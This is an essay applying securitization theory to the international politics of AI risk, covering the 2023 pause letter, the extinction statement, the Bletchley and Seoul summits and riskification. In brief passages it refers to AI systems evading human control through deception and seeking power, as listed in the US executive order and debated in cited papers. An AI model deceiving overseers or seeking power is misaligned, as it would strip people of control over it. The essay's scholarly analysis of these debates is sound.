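# Securitization and desecuritization of AI risk in international politics

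## What it means to make something a security issue

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Desecuritization moves an issue out of emergency politics and back into ordinary bargaining, or off the agenda. Researchers in Copenhagen developed both ideas in the late 1980s and the 1990s, with the Cold War much in mind. Other scholars have since applied them to migration, terrorism, HIV/AIDS, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI).

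Governments have changed how they talk about AI several times in a few years. In November 2023, Britain gathered officials and company heads at Bletchley Park to discuss whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, might cause catastrophic harm. By the Paris summit of February 2025, the focus had shifted to investment and opportunity, and in 2026 some of the emergency language came back. There was also a separate alarm about a rival state getting ahead. Whether either alarm helps states cooperate or feeds rivalry and secrecy depends on what happens after someone raises it, which is what the Copenhagen researchers built their theory to study.

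### Security as something people do with words

Scholars and officials long used "security" mainly for the defence of the state against armies. During the 1980s, a newer generation wanted the word to cover poverty, pollution and human rights as well. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver criticised both camps for assuming that security is an objective condition and that more of it is always better. He argued that the word is historically tied to defence and the state. Calling pollution a security problem therefore encourages people to look for an enemy and puts the state in charge of the response, which may be a poor way to reduce pollution.

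Wæver proposed treating security as a speech act. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances perform an action instead of describing something. For example, a person who says "I do" at a wedding gets married by saying it. Wæver argued that a minister who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it.

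Wæver traced the special right that the word "security" carries to the survival of the state. He defined a security problem as one that could undercut a state's political order and so "alter the premises for all other questions". A government that loses its sovereignty can no longer decide about schools or taxes, so threats to sovereignty take priority over both. He took the pattern from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Entering a war is a political decision, but a state that has entered one must fight by the logic of war, which pushes each side to use everything it has. The same sequence of challenge, resistance and escalation can occur over trade or the environment without any soldiers involved.

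### The five parts

Three years later, Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the argument into a framework that others could apply in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They placed public issues on a scale. Governments leave non-political issues alone. Political issues require government decisions and money, and are debated under the usual rules. A securitized issue is placed above ordinary debate because the relevant audience has accepted that survival is at stake. An issue's place on the scale has little to do with its death toll. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, compares road accidents with terrorism. Traffic kills far more people each year, yet most societies tolerate it, while governments have used the terrorist threat to justify mass surveillance and war since September 2001.

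An issue needs five things to become a security issue. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, declares an existential threat. The referent object is the thing whose survival is at stake, which may be a state, an economy, a religious community or a species. The actor addresses an audience, those whose acceptance the claim needs, who may be voters, legislators, officials or other governments. The actor also asks for extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, seizure or the use of force, that nobody would accept under the normal rules of politics.

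A toy case from Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, an online essay on AI and national security, makes the parts easier to see. Country A builds a coal power station near its border with country B, and the smoke kills ten of B's citizens every year. If B bombed the station, the world would think its government had gone mad. Now suppose A fires a missile into B and kills five people. Bombing the launch site is suddenly a live option, though half as many have died. One way to fill in the two cases is this:

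| Part | The missile | The power station |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | B's prime minister, on television that night | Nobody so far; the environment minister complains |
| Existential threat | A's readiness to attack, and the next missile | None; officials count the smoke as a health cost |
| Referent object | B as a sovereign state | None; sick citizens need help, but B's survival is not in doubt |
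| Audience | Parliament, voters, B's allies | Nobody whose consent to an emergency B needs |
| Extraordinary measures | An air strike on A's territory | None; B asks for filters, sues or bargains |

Intention explains much of the difference. Pollution is mostly an accident, as Wæver noted of environmental dangers in general, whereas the practice of security developed around conflicts in which one state tries to force another to submit to its will. B's prime minister could still announce that A is gassing the border provinces in order to empty them, and ask parliament for permission to destroy the station. Every box in the right-hand column would then have an entry, although the air would be no dirtier than before. The announcement would be a securitizing move, and it might well fail.

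Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde used the term "facilitating conditions" for the things that make a move more likely to succeed. The wording has to follow a recognisable plot: a threat to survival, a point of no return, and a way out if people act now. The speaker needs standing with the audience. It also helps if the alleged threat resembles dangers that people already know, which is true of tanks on a border but not of a slow change in the chemistry of the air. Wæver also wrote in his 1995 chapter that a government needs the physical means to block the danger it names, and that the attempt is risky because a leader who stakes the state's authority on stopping something may fail.

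Later scholars gave much more weight to the context of a speech. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka 2016), a review of the literature, separates the immediate setting, such as an interview or a summit, from the wider background of institutions, class and culture. Both can affect which speakers get a hearing. On this view, the same sentence about the end of the world has a different effect in a seminar than at a meeting of heads of government.

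### When a move succeeds

In 1995 Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), however, such a declaration is only a "securitizing move", and the issue becomes securitized if and when the audience accepts it.

It is less clear whether securitization also requires emergency action. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, found that passages in Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's book conflict on this point. One passage lists emergency action and rule-breaking among the components of securitization. Another says that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure, so long as the threat gains enough resonance to make such measures legitimate. Floyd reconciles the two by proposing that a securitization exists once the audience accepts the threat and succeeds once extraordinary measures follow.

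For AI, the sensible test is to count a securitization as successful only if the audience accepted the threat and someone then took measures that ordinary politics would have refused. If governments accept the threat but do nothing unusual about it, the move is only half complete. If a government takes such measures without the audience's acceptance, it got its powers by some route other than persuasion. If neither condition is met, the move has failed. This test is stricter than the looser passage in the 1998 book, and should be, because signing a statement of concern commits a government to very little. It also guards against a habit Balzacq and colleagues found among researchers in the field, who have mostly studied successful cases.

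The word "extraordinary" is the weak point, because democratic leaders usually pass new laws in an emergency rather than suspend existing ones. Floyd therefore counts a measure in a liberal democracy as exceptional if it consists of new laws or emergency powers that people would permit only because of the threat, or if the state uses its existing security apparatus on an issue it had not handled before. She treats whatever a government can do under existing, non-emergency law as ordinary. Mark Salter, another theorist she discusses, looks for new executive powers and does not count the continuation of an old policy.

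These definitions are usable but imprecise. Parliaments pass new laws about everything, so the definitions depend mostly on the clause "only because of the threat", which requires judging what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence is usually what the same government refused a few years earlier, or still refuses for comparable technologies.

Floyd would drop much of the Copenhagen School's framework, including the role of the audience and the requirement that the threat be existential. The Copenhagen account holds that security is whatever actors make of it, so she sees no good reason for scholars to overrule the actors by setting a threshold for what counts as securitization. She asks whether someone declared a threat, whether that person or someone acting on their instructions then changed their behaviour, and whether the actor justified the change by citing the threat.

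Wæver had already answered a similar critic, Jef Huysmans, by asking how anyone would recognise a new kind of security as security without a fixed form to look for. Wæver's argument is the stronger one, at least for AI. Under Floyd's test, a minister who warned about AI and then commissioned a routine study could count as having securitized it, and we could no longer distinguish emergency politics from ordinary politics. Her last condition is still worth keeping, because we can learn little about a securitizing move from an extraordinary measure unless someone justified the measure by the threat.

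### Who has to agree

The audience is the most problematic part of the theory. Securitization depends on the audience's acceptance, yet the theory's founders barely described the audience. Balzacq and colleagues quote the political theorist Michael Williams, who called the concept "radically underdeveloped", and Wæver has conceded that it needs a better definition. One scholar suggested treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, so it would still be unclear how much change is enough.

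Scholars revised the theory partly by no longer looking for a single audience. Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a speaker, so a claim that alarms scientists may not interest a cabinet. Since some of these groups can only express approval or disapproval, Balzacq and colleagues recommend finding the "enabling audience", the one whose consent empowers somebody to act.

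Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, used Britain's 2003 decision to invade Iraq to distinguish two kinds of support that the prime minister, Tony Blair, needed. The public could give moral support to the claim that Iraq's weapons were a security issue, while Parliament could give formal support to the extraordinary measure of going to war. According to Balzacq and colleagues' account of the case, Blair went to war with Parliament's agreement but without winning over the public. Roe concluded that formal support was more crucial. He divided securitization into two stages: identification, where people agree that a threat exists, and mobilization, where they agree to do something drastic about it.

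Many moves fail between those stages. B's parliament might fully believe the warning about the poisoned border provinces and still vote against the air strike because it could start a war. The gap is wider among states because there is no world parliament to give formal support. Each government has to consent for itself, and one that has signed a joint warning can still refuse inspectors. Balzacq and colleagues leave open whether a threat can come to dominate a society's politics without any audience ever explicitly agreeing to it, a question that bears on AI.

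### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver usually preferred desecuritization, for political reasons. He warned that power holders can always use the security label to gain control of an issue, and that pressing them for change is like playing against an opponent who can change the rules during the game.

Eastern Europe before 1989 was his clearest case. Communist governments tied public order to the survival of the regime, so almost any contact with the West could count as a threat and justify a crackdown. Western politicians who wanted change had to avoid provoking that response. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, spoke of stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome it. By accepting the existing order, West Germany removed one of the regimes' excuses, and diplomats could then negotiate over which contacts were normal and which were interference. Egbert Jahn, a German peace researcher,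 described the task as turning threats into challenges that ordinary means could handle. By 1989 the ruling circles had lost confidence in themselves, nobody wanted to step forward and call for order, and appeals to "security" abruptly stopped being effective.

Wæver drew from this the slogan "less security, more politics!" By less security he meant desecuritization, not insecurity. A state is secure when it has a response to a security problem and insecure when it has none, but it has the problem in both cases. After desecuritization, the issue is no longer treated as a question of survival, so people can compromise over it, postpone it or lose interest in it.

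Wæver acknowledged that the security label was useful. Buzan had pointed out its power to mobilize people and resources, which is why environmental campaigners wanted it, but Wæver still advised them against it. Some later critics think he was wrong about the climate because the crisis is dire enough to need emergency treatment. The same disagreement runs through the politics of AI. Emergency powers do harm with no matching benefit if ordinary politics can deal with the danger in time, but if it cannot, desecuritization amounts to giving up.

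### Humanity as the thing to protect

In 1995 Wæver held that the concept of security refers to the state, and that "global security" was an unclear idea with no tradition behind it. He later loosened this view. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) started from the school's explanation that states dominate security politics because they and similar groups easily cast each other as threats, while a speaker who appeals to something larger has trouble finding an audience. They then asked whether more happened above the state level than this explanation allowed, and proposed the concept of macrosecuritization.

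In a macrosecuritization, the referent object (the thing to be protected) is larger than a state. It may be a civilisation or a political creed, such as "the West" or socialism, and in debates about AI it is humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that the large threat also organizes smaller ones beneath it, so that many national security policies come to be understood in terms of one central danger. National securitization aims to protect a single state, usually from another state. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that the two can operate together, although competition between states often undermines the coordination that a global danger requires. The political scientist Nathan Sears went further, arguing that national securitization tends to displace macrosecuritization.

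The audience problem is worse when the claim is made on behalf of humanity, because nobody holds an office that speaks for humanity and humanity cannot vote. Buzan and Wæver came close to saying that the relevant audiences are impossible to identify, which Balzacq and colleagues criticise as making the problem harder than it needs to be. For AI, the audience in practice is the governments able to restrain the technology or refuse to, and the acceptance of the most powerful counts most.

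In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry that emergency powers claimed in the name of the species could create a global security elite that mistakes its own interests for everyone's. People who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have often defined it to exclude others. Hobson and Corry also doubt that the language of security, which developed around national sovereignty, can be applied to all of humanity without still dividing people into us and them. Corry has proposed an alternative, riskification, which treats an issue as a set of conditions that could lead to harm and need lasting precaution, with no enemy to defeat.

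### Objections to the theory

Speeches may matter less than the Copenhagen School supposed. Scholars in a rival approach, often called the Paris School and associated with Didier Bigo, look for security in the daily work of professionals. Police officers, border guards and intelligence officers share tools, databases and habits of mind, and apply them to new problems until migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking all look like parts of one problem. Tugba Basaran, for example, studied the waiting zones where states hold people inside airports, and found that these seemingly exceptional places often rest on ordinary laws. None of this requires a leader to declare an emergency or an audience to accept one. So officials may be treating AI as a security matter even without alarming speeches about it, particularly through export licensing and secrecy rules.

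In *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (2008), Matt McDonald argued more generally that the framework is too narrow. It focuses on the speech of dominant actors, the moment at which they intervene, and the naming of threats, but he thought people also construct security in other ways. Lene Hansen, who works within the Copenhagen tradition, had made the related argument that people exposed to violence because of their gender may be unable to speak about it safely, so a theory focused on speech will miss them. Juha Vuori defends the speech-act reading. He argues that it can take context seriously without becoming a general account of social causes, and that it has the value of keeping attention on the responsibility of the person who chose to speak of security. Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit made the harsher charge that the theory rests on racist assumptions, which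 Wæver and Buzan vehemently rejected.

Securitization theory deliberately takes no position on whether a threat is real, which is probably the part that people who fear AI will find most frustrating. Calling an issue securitized means that someone has persuaded an audience that it is a security threat. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put it, this does not imply that the issue truly endangers a state's survival, or that it doesn't. Deogin adds that the material world affects how easily an attempt to securitize an issue succeeds, even if the social process decides the outcome. One can therefore believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field, might kill everyone, and still ask how a particular government came to say so and what it gained by saying it.

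This reply is adequate for explaining how an issue becomes a security issue, but not for judging whether it should. A leader can securitize a real plague or an invented plot by the same steps, but only the plague warrants emergency powers. Later writers on the ethics of securitization require, among other things, that an objective existential threat exist before anyone may justly invoke one. Whether AI poses such a threat is disputed, and settling the dispute requires evidence about the technology, which securitization theory cannot provide.

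### Timeline

Most of the claims and counter-claims of danger about AI gathered around a few international meetings:

- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **21–22 May 2024:** South Korea and Britain host the AI Seoul Summit.
- **10–11 February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
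- **During 2026:** The United States and China hold their summits.

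## Who declared AI an emergency in 2023, and who accepted it

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, asked all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

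### From a moratorium to a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories, among them AI researchers and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, were the securitizing actors, and the referent object was human civilization. They asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" and said such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". They called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify, and to use the time to write independently audited safety rules. If the companies did not stop quickly, they wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

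This was a complete securitizing move, with a threat, a limited time to act and a way out. The signatories were also asking for something that ordinary politics was unlikely to grant, since few governments had a law that let them order a private company to stop training software. They tried to make the idea look less strange by listing technologies that societies had already held back, such as human cloning. That month, Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, pointed to the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, two documents from 1945 in which scientists from the American atomic bomb project urged their government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning.

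On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter text. It stated that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The referent object was now the human species rather than civilization. The text no longer included a specific measure, because "a global priority" obliges nobody to do anything in particular. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble, which stated that the aim was to help people voice their worst concerns and to "open up discussion".

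The May statement probably gained its most valuable signatures by dropping the March letter's call for a pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not signed the March letter, which would have halted their own work. All three signed the May statement, which let them agree that AI might cause human extinction without having to stop training new models.

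### Where the authority came from

The signatories had no electoral mandate, so much of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists their credentials. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Writers of the standard textbooks also signed, as did the scientists behind well-known systems, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment to the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. This likened an unfamiliar danger to a familiar one, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde count among the conditions that help a securitizing move succeed.

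The scientists' authority rested on knowledge. The company heads also gained authority from warning against their own products, because people tend to believe such warnings. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, soon argued that leaders had to act because the warning came from the biggest developers. The companies also had an information advantage over the states that were supposed to supervise them, because no standards existed for testing the most advanced systems, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023).

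Neither group could act on the warning alone. A company that paused by itself would lose ground to its competitors, and a professor cannot inspect a data centre in another country. In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak argued that companies should not mark their own homework and that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe". He added that no state could manage AI alone because it crosses borders. A government therefore had to take the warning to other governments.

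### How Britain turned the claim into diplomacy

On 24 May, six days before the extinction statement was published, Sunak met privately with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. According to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed voluntary steps that the laboratories were considering and risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". *The Guardian* reported the next day that Downing Street had acknowledged an existential risk from AI for the first time.

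The visitors also argued that Britain should lead an international summit on governing AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. A House of Lords committee had raised the idea in 2018. In June, Sunak announced a summit. He wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", so national standing was part of the appeal from the start.

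In July 2023, Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first debate on AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told members that the technology's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences went further, saying that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. The speakers' proposals were modest compared with these warnings. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body, Zeng suggested a working group, and Jack Clark of Anthropic wanted better ways to test AI systems.

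Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in full in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September. She spoke of "a narrowing window of opportunity" and of AI's risks and benefits for humanity. She then attached the new threat to a bill already halfway through the legislature, asking the European Parliament to finish the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. She also called for minimum global standards and an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

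In his October speech, Sunak quoted the same sentence about extinction, but within a minute or so he told his audience that this was not something to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen, adding, "I don't want to be alarmist". Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and proposed an expert panel, but claimed none of the special rights that Wæver associated with the word "security". Although security is usually linked with secrecy, he published an analysis of AI risks that included an assessment by the intelligence services, a step he called "highly unusual".

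Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". His officials were negotiating the wording, and any reference to extinction had apparently been dropped before the delegations arrived.

On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its strongest sentence warns of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories of the March letter had feared the "loss of control of our civilization", whereas the governments wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and "respective risk-based policies",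 which they accepted might differ with national circumstances, but they did not ask anyone to stop anything. The actors were now states, and they were protecting people in general.

*Taking control*, an October 2023 paper by one group of campaigners, set out three possible results for the Bletchley summit before it took place. For an "adequate" result, participants would have to acknowledge that continued development of frontier AI posed a risk of extinction, and agree in principle that governments must limit it. Voluntary measures that left extinction out were "insufficient", and the summit's result fell into this category. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary by a writer who takes the danger very seriously, also criticizes the Declaration for neglecting existential risk, though it judges the summit well worth having.

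### What each audience accepted

The American public, at least, seems to have accepted the threat fairly readily. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. But the centre had an interest in a high figure, and respondents could agree without committing to anything. The poll figure also doesn't show what they wanted done. In Roe's terms, they were giving moral support, which does not authorise anyone to take measures such as closing a laboratory.

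Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger "the very existence of humanity". She then asked whether it was not also existential when an old man lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or a young father went to prison after a biased facial recognition match. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, complained that she had endorsed existential risk without any of Sunak's caveats. That criticism fits only the first few minutes of her speech. In the rest, she kept the word "existential" but changed the referent object from the species to the individual and to democracy, which moved most of the subject back to ordinary social policy.

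Support for legislation was harder to win. According to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made safety testing mandatory and companies liable for harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill was ordinary legislation and much milder than a moratorium, so its failure suggests that a moratorium was a long way off.

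The companies acknowledged the danger and agreed to let others examine their models on terms they found acceptable, but no leading developer observed the six-month pause. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had encouraged the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit.

Most other governments treated the threat as possible but unproven. At the UN Security Council, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister said that states should negotiate a treaty "in the event that credible evidence emerges" of an existential risk. The United Arab Emirates warned against rules so rigid that they would hold back emerging countries. According to Digital Watch's *Insights from UN Security Council's AI meeting, key takeaways* (2023), Russia's ambassador questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI and proposed several years of expert discussion instead. The American delegate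 worried instead about governments using AI for censorship and repression.

China's acceptance mattered most because it was the only country besides the United States with AI companies near the frontier. Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023) reported that China's ambassador said in July that AI must not become a "runaway horse", but the dangers he listed were false information, unemployment and misuse by terrorists. At Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, offered more dialogue on safety, and Reuters quoted him as saying that countries "have equal rights to develop and use AI" whatever their size. The state news agency's report, Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), emphasised his delegation's request for more representation of developing countries. By signing the Declaration, China accepted that frontier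 AI might cause a catastrophe, but Wu's remarks suggest it did not accept that this risk gave anyone the right to hold other countries back.

Some in Britain had opposed inviting China to the summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes a letter in which Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, asked him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies. Sunak replied that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. In his *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he cited China's signature as proof that the doubters were wrong. In the same speech, on the second day of the summit, he announced that "like-minded governments" and companies would test new models together before release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies.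 China, which had helped to name the danger on the first day, was not among them.

### Did anyone take an emergency measure?

Acceptance of the threat meets only half of the test set out earlier. For the other half, an extraordinary measure, there are five candidates.

| Measure | What it involved | Could a company decline? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Government staff test new models | Yes |
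| US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Officials write standards for testing models | Yes |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2 November 2023 | Governments and companies cooperate on tests before release | Yes |
| US executive order, 30 October 2023 | Developers report very large training runs and safety test results | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies publish the level of risk at which they would act | Yes |

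The institutes were new but not extraordinary, since governments routinely set up research bodies. The £100 million that Sunak had put into the British institute's predecessor, a taskforce, was a large sum for the field but a small one for a state. The institutes could examine a model only with its developer's permission, whereas a restaurant inspector doesn't need the owner's. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025 with just an announcement.

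President Joe Biden's executive order is hard to classify. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) presents the American measures of that week as building on it. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, to require companies to notify the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual additions and multiplications) and to hand over the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order listed evading human control through deception among the abilities that could make a model dangerous enough to report. The threat that the scientists had described was therefore part of the stated reason for the duty.

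Floyd would probably count Biden's order as an exceptional measure, because a state was applying an existing security instrument to something new. It would not count under the stricter test. The Commerce Department had long used the same emergency law to send compulsory surveys to American industry, and the order in effect added another. The order gave officials no power to stop a training run, and its general reporting threshold was higher than the computing power used to train any model publicly known at the time.

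Delegates went further at Seoul. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), states would work out which levels of risk should trigger which responses, while sixteen companies would publish their own thresholds before the next summit, in France. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This was the closest anyone came to the pause demanded in March 2023, but each company would choose its own stopping point, judge for itself whether it had reached it, and face no penalty for carrying on.

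None of the five qualifies. The audiences accepted a weaker threat than the scientists had named, and they did not adopt the emergency measure, which no government at Bletchley proposed. Roe's distinction between identifying a threat and mobilizing against it fits 2023 well, except that the threat was weakened as it was identified. "Extinction" became "catastrophic harm", probably because 28 governments could sign the second but not the first, though blunter warnings returned in 2026. Bletchley mixed the language of threat with the language of risk, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the same mixture in 25 American texts.

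### Interest and distraction

The most common suspicion is that declaring AI an emergency suited the companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* points out that American policy documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement, praised the voluntary rules of American companies "a few seconds later", and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch thinks the executives could see how the phrase "existential risk" helped them without needing a secret meeting.

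Von der Leyen's full speech is less damning than that summary. Between the quotation and the voluntary rules, she called for the AI Act "as soon as possible" and for an international panel, and she presented the voluntary promises as a stopgap until the law came into force. The difference between the March and May texts is better evidence for the charge, because the heads of the leading companies joined the campaign once it no longer included any demands on them. By the end of the year they had met a prime minister, attended a summit as partners and taken on almost no new legal duties.

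Commercial interest cannot explain the whole movement, though. Hinton and Bengio had no model to sell, and what the March letter proposed would have cost the industry a lot of money. Clark warned the Security Council of "regulatory capture", in which companies come to control the bodies meant to regulate them. His warning may have been candour or good positioning. Either way, a motive for raising an alarm is not evidence that the alarm is false. When the people raising it have an interest, it makes sense to look for independent evidence, which the institutes were meant to provide.

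Other critics objected more to the summit's subject than to who was speaking. Two days before it began, 122 non-governmental organisations wrote to Sunak to complain that industry voices dominated and that harms already happening were being neglected. Crooked Timber (2023), an academic blog, gave the examples of people who had lost state benefits because of faulty systems and refugees who had lost asylum claims because of bad machine translation. It accused the summit of ignoring such cases in favour of dangers "hundreds of years from now".

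The governments at Bletchley were worried about the successors of models then on sale, and Sunak wanted his institute ready to test the next generation in 2024. The Declaration also has a paragraph on fairness, privacy and bias, ahead of the one on catastrophe, but the organisers chose to leave most of these issues out of the summit. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a deliberately narrow scope, confined to the safety of the most advanced general models. It is harder to show that the narrow scope took anything away from people whom AI was already harming. The AI Act, the one big law under negotiation, covered both concerns. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models to it and kept the rules on present uses.

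A more serious objection is that the case for existential risk from AI is poorly supported. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", with little attention to the infrastructure, companies and institutions that such a future would require. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes one of the two main arguments for the danger, which holds that capable AI systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. It contends that an "unprecedented level of international concern" needs a correspondingly strong argument.

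Sunak in effect answered that a small chance of an enormous loss is reason enough to act. That reasoning supports the testing institute he set up, which is worth having even if the danger is improbable, because it costs little and might reveal whether the danger is real. It is a much weaker defence of a moratorium, which would have imposed large and certain losses. Governments that were unsure about extinction and therefore funded some research and a questionnaire were at least consistent, though anyone who thought the evidence was already strong had good reason to be appalled.

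### Who may speak for humanity

In the summer of 2023, soon after Sunak's meetings with industry leaders made the news, Hobson and Corry wrote an essay criticizing Nathan Sears's proposal to make the survival of humanity a goal of security policy. They argued that this proposal is itself a securitizing move, because it creates the "humanity" it is meant to protect. In their view, treating everyone as one endangered population hides the fact that some people produce the risk and others are more exposed to it. They also feared a global security elite, because the proposal raises the standing of whoever gets to decide what humanity is and how to save it.

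Their example of where this could lead is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which suggested that some future technology might make mass destruction so easy that only extreme worldwide surveillance and policing could prevent it. Hobson and Corry also noticed a shift from threats to risks. Unlike an emergency over a looming threat, emergency powers against a merely possible harm have no natural end.

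Sunak claimed to act for everyone, but he took no emergency powers, and the body he founded had to ask companies for access. Defenders of the summit could add that someone in particular always has to put a danger to all of humanity on the agenda, and that a properly representative speaker will never appear. Much of the criticism still holds. A few American and British companies and one middle-sized government decided which danger the summit would discuss, and they gained the power to set the terms. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda endorsed the Declaration, but none of them was a party to the next day's agreement on testing the models.

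## Governing AI as a risk instead of a threat

By the standards of securitization theory, the governments at Bletchley only partly securitized AI. Olaf Corry's concept of riskification allows another reading, that they were treating AI as a kind of danger for which emergency measures are unsuitable.

### Enemies and conditions

In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) answered scholars who thought that risk had become the new security, and that governments were making exceptional measures permanent and using them against hypothetical dangers. Corry argued that they had treated two different ways of speaking as one. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an army massed at a border, while a risk is a set of conditions that make harm possible, such as a town's position on a flood plain. A state can defeat an army, but it can only manage a flood plain, by building higher and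 keeping the drains clear for as long as people live there.

A government that securitizes an issue tries to defend the referent object against an outsider, whereas one that riskifies the issue tries to reform the referent object so that it is harder to hurt. Morsut and Engen (2023), in *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*, quote Corry's phrase for the usual result of riskification, "programmes for permanent changes". They add that a threat normally has an identifiable source and a rough date, while a risk may have many sources and no date.

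The third possibility is ordinary politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells set out all three in a scheme they adapted from *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024). The last row of the table below applies the scheme to the coal power station on the border between countries A and B.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
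| Grammar | Something is about to harm what we value | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | The issue is manageable and open to adjustment |
| Imperative | Defend against the outside danger | Improve governance and make the referent object more resilient | Get the most benefit by trading one good against another |
| Effect | Justifies secrecy and unconstrained action | Justifies precaution and safety margins | Justifies compromise |
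| The smoke from A | Destroy the station before A empties the border provinces | Monitor the air permanently and set limits well below the harmful level | Accept some smoke in return for cheap electricity |

The boundary between risk and ordinary politics is thin and depends mostly on the safety margin. In ordinary politics, a minister may weigh ten deaths from the smoke against lower electricity bills. A minister who treats the smoke as a risk sets a stricter limit than the evidence requires and keeps to it even when the trade looks attractive. Governments don't always say which approach they are taking. Rhinard and colleagues found national climate plans that treated the issue as a security risk while presenting it as "business as usual".

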